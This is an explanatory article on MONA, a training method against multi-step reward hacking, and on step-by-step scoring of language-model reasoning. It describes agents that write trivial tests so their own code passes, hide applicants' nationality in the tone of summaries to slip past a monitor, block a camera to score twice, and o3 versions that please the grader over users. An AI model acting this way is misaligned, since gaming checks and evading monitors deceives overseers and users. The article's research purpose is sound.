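The agent can therefore still learn a detour if the overseer can foresee its use. Training gives it no reason to learn other detours, because an agent that happened to wander round the wall would get credit at the goal only for its last move. But MONA doesn't prevent the trained agent from taking any step, and a harmful step earns a high score if the overseer approves of it.

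How much the agent loses depends on how good the approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent learns an optimal policy if the approval for each step equals the best return available afterwards. If the approval instead equals the return a particular expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert from every state. It can do better because it compares all possible next steps instead of copying the expert's usual one, as an imitator would. If approvals are wrong by at most e, the argument about greedy agents still applies, and each choice loses at most 2e. A task of T steps without discounting therefore loses at most 2eT, so errors of 0.01 over 50 steps could reduce the return by as much as 1.

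### Why the agent has no reason to prepare a hack

The safety argument for MONA is a theorem about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw the task as a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to its reward and to the next state. They apply a criterion from earlier work, under which the agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its current action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action.

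In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and its reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count. The agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate result of its action, but no later state or reward. For example, it gains nothing from blocking a camera now so that it can score twice later.

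The proof assumes that the overseer judges each step without waiting to see its results. If approval depended on later states, new arrows would run from those states to the approval, and the agent would again have an incentive to control them. Even under the theorem, the agent has an incentive to win approval for its current step by any means, including a misleading explanation, so MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues still consider MONA progress because a single step is easier to judge than a longer plan and can usually do less damage.

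"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tested MONA in three settings built to make multi-step hacking likely and easy to recognise. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same feedback and differed only in whether the rewards for later steps counted towards earlier ones.

### Code that passes its own tests

In the code-writing task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases for it, and then writes a program. A second copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of these tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The problems were too easy for the model, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement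 through training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had learned to write trivial tests for its own programs. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents achieved a higher measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on a separate set of good tests that neither method used in training.

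A strict steady-progress rule on the step scores would not have caught this hack. Ten copies of a correct test all count as correct, so the agent could get full marks for both steps without any setback. MONA worked here because the reward for the program never counted towards the tests, so the agent had no reason to make them easy.

Some agents also cheated within a single step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this gave no advantage in the end, but only because such programs are long and the scoring penalised length.

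### Loans and a forbidden clue

The loan task is built so that the accuracy an agent loses by not using nationality is known in advance. Farquhar and colleagues generated imaginary applications and marked each for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. They flipped 30% of the marks at random, then made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow, which the agent may use, therefore matches the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality, which it may not use, always matches.

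A right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that uses only cash flow can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per application, while one that uses nationality can earn the full 1, so giving up the forbidden clue lowers the expected reward by 0.6. This gap depends on the share of flipped marks and doesn't measure how much reward MONA would lose in other settings. If cash flow had agreed with the answer 90% of the time, the gap would have been 0.2.

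The agent writes a summary of the application, then decides from the summary alone. A monitor, another language model, deducts up to one point if the summary reveals the applicant's nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without mentioning it. It scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, close to the most it could earn honestly, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

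To test whether this was really a multi-step hack, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model that had not taken part in the training. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model's decisions scored nearly as well as the agent's own, so a biased summary was enough to score well. Later the agent scored higher than the frozen model, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had come to depend on each other. MONA prevented both versions of the hack because the decision's reward never counted towards the summary.

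In both language-model tasks, the overseer judged the first step crudely. The test score ignored coverage, and the loan monitor looked only for nationality. MONA agents still learned to do the tasks well, but each task had only two steps, so the overseer had little to foresee.

### The camera and the horizon

The third setting allowed longer plans. It was the grid from the first section, where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to deliver one box and stop. Before the step penalty, the hack earns a measured reward of 2, while the intended behaviour earns 1. The designers' own standard subtracts 1 for the second box, so the hack scores 0 on it.

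This setting let them vary the horizon. With a horizon of M steps, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big].$$

The agent works out M steps for itself and relies on the overseer for whatever comes after them. M = 1 is MONA, and an M as long as the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. (The printed formula runs one step further, but the experiments count MONA as M = 1.)

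A longer horizon can let an agent find detours that the overseer fails to see, just as looking six steps ahead would get the greedy agent around the wall. But an agent that looks six steps ahead could also find a six-step hack.

Farquhar and colleagues used the return a well-behaved agent would still earn from each state as the approval, adding random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They then varied M from 1 to 50.

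With exact approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended and never hacked, but hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task. This isn't surprising, because a useful move and a wasted one differ in value by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a reward of 1, so a small error can reverse their order. Agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to do well, but even when the noise was large, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

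Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse for safety than having no overseer.

The safe intermediate horizon exists because the hack takes more steps than the honest solution. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, depending on the version. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The pattern was the same on larger grids, where both the honest solution and the hack take more steps. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and would have to guess low.

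The size of a step matters for the same reason. An overseer can judge a single web request fairly well, but if one step is a week of programming, the agent can fit an entire hack inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm.

Neither safety nor reward always moves in one direction as the horizon lengthens. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible return, and a two-step agent earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these returns. The one-step agent prefers 1 to −1 and takes the better path by chance. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the worse one. An agent can also reach a hack by chance if the preparation for it happens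 to look good within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a horizon of M steps excludes all longer hacks.

### Where the approval comes from

The overseer can judge a step in many ways, some of which again take the outcome into account. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, which the table lists from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main consequence |
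|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Safest, but the agent learns only steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | Allows more plans, because judging a plan is easier than making one |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack and not mention the hack |
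| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Much like ordinary training, except that the agent can't learn hacks that rely on things missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and works back from the reward | The same as ordinary training |

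Farquhar and colleagues expect the method in the second row to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. In the loan task, they also tried something close to the fourth row. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that led the frozen model to base its decisions on nationality, even though the agent's horizon was still one step.

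This result limits how a designer can reduce the human effort that approval requires. A designer could score each step automatically by running the task to the end many times from that step and measuring how often it succeeds, but those scores would contain the information about outcomes that MONA has to keep out.

### Learned approval

An exact approval function is available only in toy worlds, so a practical overseer would probably be a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a first attempt to build one for the camera grid. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled steps, one to predict whether the agent would end up behaving as intended and the other whether it would end up hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

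| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 steps |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 steps |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 steps |

The top two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The bottom row comes from Heath's own work.

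The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% cannot be attributed to the imperfect overseer, because the 11.9% result came after much less training. That training lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length attempts at a task that can last 50 steps on this grid. The agents in the other rows trained about 650 times longer. An agent with perfect approval might also have failed most of the time after so little training.

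The zero in the hacking column is also weak evidence of safety. The hack takes more steps than the honest solution, and an agent that can rarely deliver one box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera and deliver two. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most settings had only one training run. Heath tried several kinds of approval, horizons of one and four steps, and budgets of up to 3,072 steps, and strong hacking did not return in any of the learned-approval runs. Running the same code for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually learns the task, the hack or neither.

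### Tests that are still missing

All of these tasks were designed to contain a hack that earns reward. That is the right choice for showing that MONA prevents hacking, but it doesn't show what the method gives up when the measured reward is sound and the agent's surprising plans are good. A reader of the researchers' online post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being hackable. Farquhar and colleagues replied that they would like to see such tests too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start and found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team has since moved on to other projects.

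An attempt at a fourth setting failed for a different reason. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

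As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on larger language models. The problem it addresses has become easier to find. Farquhar and colleagues saw little serious reward hacking in current systems when the method came out, but *SpecBench* (2026) reports that three coding agents hacked about 70% to 84% of the time on one benchmark, which asks for faster low-level code. The gap between measured and real performance widened as the agents got more steps, apparently because most of the honest improvements came early. Asking the agents to criticise their own work helped only under narrow conditions. These agents were searching for better code within a task, so the results don't show whether a shorter horizon in training would have helped.

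### The case against short-sighted training

The most developed criticism of this approach, *Arguments Against Myopic Training* by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, was published in 2020, before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues credit it as a main source of one of their own doubts.

Ngo's most practical objection is that approval demands more of the overseer than ordinary training does. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the training process identifies which steps led to it. With approval, the overseer has to understand in advance every mechanism that the agent should learn to use. Training a Go program this way would have required people who already understood the value of its moves, which Ngo estimates would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

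Part of the answer is that nobody can wait for the outcome of a plan lasting many years, so somebody has to predict it under any method. To help overseers, Farquhar and colleagues suggest forecasting exercises, long research into a single step, or having the agent explain why the step is worth taking. The agent can also recover from mistakes. In the discussion of the post, they consider an agent that is booking a restaurant table and wins approval for clicking on the menu by mistake. At the next step, the overseer can approve going back, though a strict rule might forbid it. They expect such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. None of this removes the drawback for plans that no overseer can follow even with help, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it does.

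Ngo also argued that the distinction between approval and reward is thinner than it looks. Take any approval function M, which gives a score to each action a in each state s, and define a reward for moving from s to s′ by

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

An agent that maximises the total of R over the whole task should choose the same actions as one that maximises M one step at a time. Ordinary training adds the future value, γ max M(s′,a′), which cancels the term that the formula subtracts and leaves M. On the wall grid, let M be the full score of each move under an overseer who knows the way round. The best first move scores 0.60 and the best second move 0.65, so R for the first move is −0.05. This is the ordinary penalty for a move, so the formula has recovered the original reward. If both kinds of training favour the same behaviour, it's hard to see why one should be safer.

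The mathematics is right, but the conversion requires the designer to change the reward as well as the training method. Farquhar and colleagues kept the feedback the same and changed only the horizon, and hacking occurred in one case but not the other. In practice, designers also don't start from M and convert it. A designer who uses approval chooses the score for each step directly, while one who rewards outcomes never sees the step scores that those rewards imply, some of which may favour steps that no person would approve. Rewarding outcomes over long periods also tends to make certain intermediate goals useful whatever the task, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. MONA would reward steps towards those goals only if an overseer approved of them.

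The agent might also manipulate the overseer into approving. Ngo imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail to judge its quality, the propaganda may persuade them too, and they will reward the plan. But with only a vague idea of the book, they can't teach the agent to write a good novel. Farquhar and colleagues' safest form of approval avoids some of this problem because the overseer predicts how they would finish the book themselves, not how the agent would. However, the agent then can't learn to write a book that the overseer wouldn't know how to continue. The objection still applies to the more permissive forms, and its seriousness depends on whether manipulative plans need more exact prediction than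 useful ones. Ngo doubts that they do, since building a rocket depends on exact details at least as much as persuading somebody does.

The remaining objection is that an agent trained without regard to the future may still take the future into account. If the overseer favors steps with good long-term effects, an agent that thinks about those effects will do well, and it might then pursue long-term goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern. An agent could reason about its own situation and pick a step that commits its later selves to a plan, even though training never rewarded it for this. The researchers don't think this is inevitable, but they offer no guarantee against it.

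An update to the paper a few months later showed how much the results depend on a model's habits before training. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training. Existing habits can also favor honesty. In early versions of the coding task, the model hardly ever tried to cheat, and both methods produced honest agents.

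MONA can remove hacking as well as prevent it, at least in a simple case. Farquhar and colleagues took a small neural network that always hacked on the camera grid and used MONA to train it to deliver one box and stop. A network of that size cannot reason about its own training or make commitments for its later selves, so the experiment doesn't test the concern they share with Ngo.

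## Experiments with language models whose reasoning is scored step by step

The language-model tasks in the MONA experiments had only two steps each. On a hard mathematics problem, a language model may write dozens of steps, and researchers have trained other models to score each one. In this section, higher scores are better. The scores influence which of several finished solutions a system picks, or which habits training strengthens, so a low score for a detour makes detours rarer but does not by itself forbid them.

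Most step scorers also rate a step's correctness rather than its progress toward a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) shows a solution that searches for an odd number by trial and error. It finds 4, which isn't odd, then −6, which is negative, and finally 17. The paper's scorer accepted every step because each statement was true. A correctness score doesn't penalize detours like this one, but it does penalize a detour in which the model writes something false and then corrects it.

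### How a process reward model works

A process reward model is a language model trained to score steps. To build theirs, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems, one step per line, and paid people to label the steps. The labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but did not move the solution forward, and negative otherwise. The researchers trained the model on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions, and its score for a step is the probability that the step is not negative.

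Early on, the labellers rated several suggestions for each next step. The solution then continued from a random positive suggestion, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress, like the agent on the wall grid that alternates between 4 and 5.

The labels provide little information about how to recover from a mistake. Lightman and colleagues' labellers mostly stopped at the first mistake, so their scorer was trained on few examples of what a good solver does next. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake, which could be any step that the solver would have to undo. They then labelled every later step incorrect, even if it corrected the mistake.

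To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a coat costs 40 euros, the shop takes 25% off, and the customer then pays 10% tax. A model writes:

1. A quarter of 40 is 10.
2. So the sale price is 40 + 10 = 50.
3. Wait, a discount lowers the price, so it is 40 − 10 = 30.
4. The tax on 30 is 3, so the customer pays 33.

In this example, the scorer gives 0.9 to a step that is right for this problem and 0.1 to one that is not. The table compares this solution with a three-step one that reaches 30 directly and a four-step one that leaves the mistake uncorrected and ends at 55.

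| Way of combining | No mistake | Mistake, then correction | Mistake never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.0009 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The minimum does not reward the recovery, since the corrected solution scores the same as the one that stays wrong to the end. The product ranks the corrected solution above the wrong one, but it can never rise. It falls from 0.9 to 0.09 at the mistake, then to 0.081 at the correction. The sum rewards the recovery too much. The corrected solution scores higher than the one without a mistake because it has an extra good step, so a model trained on the sum could raise its score by padding its work or by making mistakes in order to correct them.

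Changing how the step scores are combined doesn't help if the training labels give no credit for correcting a mistake. A scorer trained on Uesato and colleagues' labels should give 0.1 to steps 3 and 4 as well. The corrected solution would then have the same four scores as the wrong one, so any formula for combining them would rate the two solutions equally.

Lightman and colleagues rated each solution by the product of its step scores, which picked a correct solution for 78.2% of their test problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum step score. Neither rating can rise after a mistake, so comparing them doesn't show how much is lost by denying credit for recovery.

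When a system chooses among many attempts at a problem, it can discard those that contain a corrected mistake and still find the right answer, as long as another attempt is correct and free of mistakes. If 5% of attempts are correct and mistake-free, a batch of 100 contains at least one 99.4% of the time. If only 0.1% are, the batch contains one less than 10% of the time, and a corrected attempt may be the only one with the right answer. Discarding corrected attempts should therefore lose right answers mainly on the hardest problems, where mistake-free attempts are rare.

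### Early comparisons with outcome scores

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome supervision, using school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions step by step. The difference in reasoning was larger. When the final answer was right, the best model trained directly on final answers still had a faulty step in 12.4% of problems, compared with 3.8% for the best step-supervised model.

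Two of the paper's side results come close to measuring the loss from forbidding detours. In one training method, the system generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, so no step was credited for what it made possible later. In another, it generated 96 whole solutions and kept the best. The resulting models got 12.9% and 12.7% of final answers wrong, which is no real difference. When the models answered test questions, choosing step by step added one to two percentage points to the error rate compared with choosing among whole solutions. That increase may have nothing to do with detours, because school word problems rarely need one and a fallible scorer has more chances to go wrong when it chooses at every step.

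Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found that step supervision worked clearly better than supervising only final answers. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests, their step scorer picked a correct solution from 100 attempts at each question 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers. The step scorer also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of scorer learned from the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

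Lightman and colleagues did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about finding good solutions and doesn't show what habits a model would learn from step scores. Penalizing detours could also have done some harm that was outweighed by the extra information in the step labels.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without step scores. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program scored each answer for correctness and for following the required format, and training reinforced the patterns in the higher-scoring answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer,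 and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reviewing its own work.

DeepSeek said it did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because models learned to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models took a lot of computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that an early attempt with process reward models failed partly because, in general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

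None of these reasons is that step scores block good detours. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, but it gave this as a reason for skipping the usual training on worked examples. R1-Zero's success is therefore weak evidence about how much models lose when step scores block detours. It shows that a model can learn to revise its work without step scores, but not how much good step scores would have hurt it.

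DeepSeek measured the effect of one mild constraint on reasoning. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so the company rewarded the later R1 model for keeping to one language. Performance fell slightly, but DeepSeek accepted this because people found the reasoning easier to read.

Training on final answers alone can also teach a model to judge individual steps, which blurs the distinction between step and outcome supervision. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model only to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, and the model becomes better at spotting faulty steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues similarly found that scorers trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels themselves.

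### Whether going back helps

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, in the same way on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches (backtracking), while Llama mostly did not. After Llama was shown examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers, which a correctness scorer would have marked down. Since the examples showed several habits at once, the gain can't be attributed to backtracking alone.

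Backtracking is not always the best use of computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared one long attempt that could backtrack with many short independent attempts that together used the same amount of computation. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown, partly because the Countdown models had learned from fixed examples of searching and copied an inefficient strategy. Later reinforcement learning improved the models that could backtrack much more than it improved the others.

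Some retreats are wasteful, as when a model doubts a correct step. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call these "reversions" and used a language model to count them in the work of five Qwen models. Reversions made up 2.1% of steps in the smallest model, which got 8.7% of answers right, and 1.0% in the largest, which got 84.2% right. The largest model took about 30 steps per solution, so it made a needless retreat roughly once in three solutions. Repetition was more common, at 7.6% of its steps, so a ban on going back would remove only a small part of the waste.

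### Five ways to score a correction

Designers have since tried several ways of treating a solution like the one about the coat.

| Design | Mistake in step 2 | Correction in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for needless retreat | Lowers the score of the whole solution | Can count as useful work |
| Score that stays low after an error | Lowers the running score | Cannot raise the running score |
| Credit for correction | Loses part of its reward | Keeps its full reward |
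| Change in the chance of success | Scores below zero | Scores above zero |
| Reward for exploration | Depends on whether it opened a new direction | Depends on whether it opened a new direction |

**Penalty for needless retreat.** SCOPE-RL, which Liu and colleagues developed at Baidu, gives a wrong final answer nothing. If the answer is right, a language model sorts the steps into five categories, and the reward is

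$$Q = u \times \prod_k (1-\lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)}.$$

Here u is the share of useful steps, N is the number of steps, and r_k is the share in each other category k. The penalty weights λ_k are 0.40 for errors, 0.25 for reversions, 0.20 for repetition and 0.05 for routine calculation.

If the judge calls every step of the coat solution useful except the mistake, the solution scores about 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the version without a mistake and 0 for the wrong one. Correcting the mistake therefore raises the score substantially, but training compares attempts at the same question with one another. It favors a corrected solution when most other attempts fail and disfavors it when most others make no mistake.

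Liu and colleagues applied this reward to a model that already averaged 65.9% on four tests. Average accuracy rose slightly, to 66.4%, and the model used 16% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). However, the model may have become able to solve a narrower range of problems. With 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, it solved 55 of them at least once before this stage of training and 52 after it. The difference of three problems could easily be due to chance, and the reward's penalties for length and repetition may also have contributed. Still, training would cause this kind of loss if it removed some unusual routes that only the hardest problems need.

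An earlier stage of the same training was stricter and helped much more. Liu and colleagues split hard problems into a chain of sub-questions and gave credit for a sub-answer only if all the earlier ones were right. The final answer earned nothing extra unless every sub-answer was right. This stage raised average accuracy to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary outcome training. The rule denies credit for recovering from a wrong sub-answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning between answers, so the model can freely revise that reasoning before giving each one. The sub-answers work like the bridge point on the wall grid and had to be found in advance. A stronger model found them after being given the final answer.

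**Scores that stay low after an error.** Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to estimate h(k), the chance that step k is the first to put the right answer out of reach. The running score is the estimated chance that no step so far has done this:

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

By this definition, a mistake that the model later corrects is not fatal, and training treats every solution with a right final answer as free of fatal steps. But the scorer has to score step 2 without access to step 3. If 30% of solutions that include step 2 go on to correct the mistake, a well-calibrated scorer sets h(2) to 0.7 and S drops to about 0.3. S cannot rise again, even after a correction makes the right answer almost certain.

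The design still did well at choosing among solutions. Given 128 attempts by a small Qwen model at each problem in a standard test, the design picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model and 49.2% for an outcome scorer. When Zhang and colleagues used the scores for training, their scoring model was also harder to exploit than its rivals, which kept giving higher scores as accuracy fell.

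He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, worried that step scores would train models to avoid trial and error. When a solution reaches the right answer, their evaluator finds where the model identifies an earlier mistake, traces it to its source, and marks the faulty steps in between. The step that identifies the mistake counts as correct. The method then groups neighbouring steps of the same kind into one block with a single reward, so a model can't increase its reward by repeating itself.

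Suppose half the attempts at the coat problem are right. Outcome training then gives every step of a right solution a weight of 1. The method of He and colleagues leaves steps 1, 3 and 4 at 1 and lowers only the weight of the mistaken step, by a constant times the share of right attempts. With a constant of 0.4, that step gets a weight of 0.8, so training still strengthens it, but less than the other steps. On a problem that the model rarely solves, the deduction shrinks towards zero, which leaves the model free to experiment where it most needs to.

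A small model trained this way on 700 problems averaged 50.1% on five tests, up from 48.1%, while the same model trained with outcome rewards on 4,250 problems reached 49.6%. A larger model reached 67.2%, compared with 65.3% when trained with outcome rewards for nearly twice as many steps. He and colleagues did not test a version that penalised the corrections, so the gain may come from the evaluator's extra information rather than its leniency. Outcome training with much more data did better than either method.

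**Change in the chance of success.** Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define progress without reference to correctness. Let p_t be the chance that a model, continuing from the end of step t, reaches the right answer. The score for step t is

$$p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

If the chance in the coat problem starts at 0.6 and is 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 after each of the four steps, the steps' scores are 0.1, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The third step, the correction, gets the highest score. A step that makes an equation longer but easier to solve also gets a positive score.

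If the model's chance of success were known exactly, even a strict steady-progress rule based on it would not reduce accuracy. The chance before a step is the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to take that step, so at least one possible step doesn't lower the chance. If the model always takes such a step on a problem it has some chance of solving within a fixed length, its chance never falls to zero. It must therefore finish with the right answer, just as an agent guided by walking distance on the wall grid never gets stuck.

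Researchers usually estimate the chance of a correct answer by having a model finish the solution many times. Setlur and colleagues recommend using a different model from the one being trained, and found that even a weaker one can help. With their scores, searches for solutions were more than 8% more accurate than with outcome scorers, and reinforcement learning reached the same performance with a fifth to a sixth of the data. But a step that prepares a successful hack would also score well, which is why MONA rules such scores out.

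In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues trained an agent to write research proposals in up to five actions, such as searching the literature or challenging an assumption. One version earned rewards only for the quality of the finished proposal. Another also earned rewards for actions that opened a new direction and for those that contributed to the result. Language models then compared each proposal with a reconstruction of one that had won funding.

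With the extra rewards, the agent won 61.6% of comparisons on originality, up from 56.3%, but only 26.2% on predicted citations, down from 29.9%. Its proposals also covered a narrower range of research approaches. The same rewards cut the originality score of a simpler agent, which couldn't choose how unconventional each action should be, from 46.6% to 6.5%. Rewarding exploration can therefore make a model explore badly, although these figures depend on automated judges, which matched human judgments about three quarters of the time.

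### When no step score worked

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), a different team from Amazon and several universities, tested small models on logic puzzles and on chains of up to 14 equations worded as restaurant prices. Half the questions had no answer, and the model had to recognise this. The team split the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored it with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these scoring methods gave any of the three models a useful signal on either task. Even a plausible score for one task did not carry over to the other.

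Blocked detours are probably not the main reason for the failure, because outcome rewards failed on the price puzzles too. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the questions. They almost never solved a problem, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Adding one correct solution to each batch of attempts worked, and took the best model to 99.3%. The added solutions searched the whole puzzle and followed the right path last, so in this experiment the models learned from examples full of detours.

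### What noisy scores hide

Errors in the scores affect all these comparisons. The labels are noisy. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' own judgements at least 75% of the time. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing scorers also typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard collections. Training then makes the errors worse because a model can learn to exploit whatever its scorer consistently gets wrong, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

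Scoring errors add up in long solutions. If a rule rejects any solution with a step marked as bad, and the scorer wrongly marks 2% of good steps as bad, the rule rejects 45% of perfect 30-step solutions and 70% of perfect 60-step ones. This penalty applies to any long solution, with or without a detour, but it can be mistaken for a penalty on detours because they make solutions longer.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the 128 attempts was correct for 90.2% of the problems, but the best scorer picked a correct one for only 56.6%. Scorers that treat later steps quite differently performed within about two points of one another, and all fell more than 30 points short of the 90.2% maximum. Until scorers improve, a loss of a few points from penalizing detours would be hard to detect.

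Estimates of the chance of success are noisy as well. Suppose a step raises the true chance from 0.5 to 0.6, and an overseer estimates each value from 16 trial runs. The step will look like a setback more than a fifth of the time, so a strict rule would often block real progress. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A program can score the steps in place of a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this by testing whether each operation takes in and returns the right type of data. This check needs no labels, and there is no learned scorer for the language model to exploit. But it covers only what the designer can state formally, and a useless step can still have the right form.

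### Pleasing the grader and thinking out of sight

Better scoring would not remove a model's incentive to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A model with this tendency could exploit any of the designs above, for example by making mistakes on purpose when corrections earn credit or hiding its doubts when retreats lose marks.

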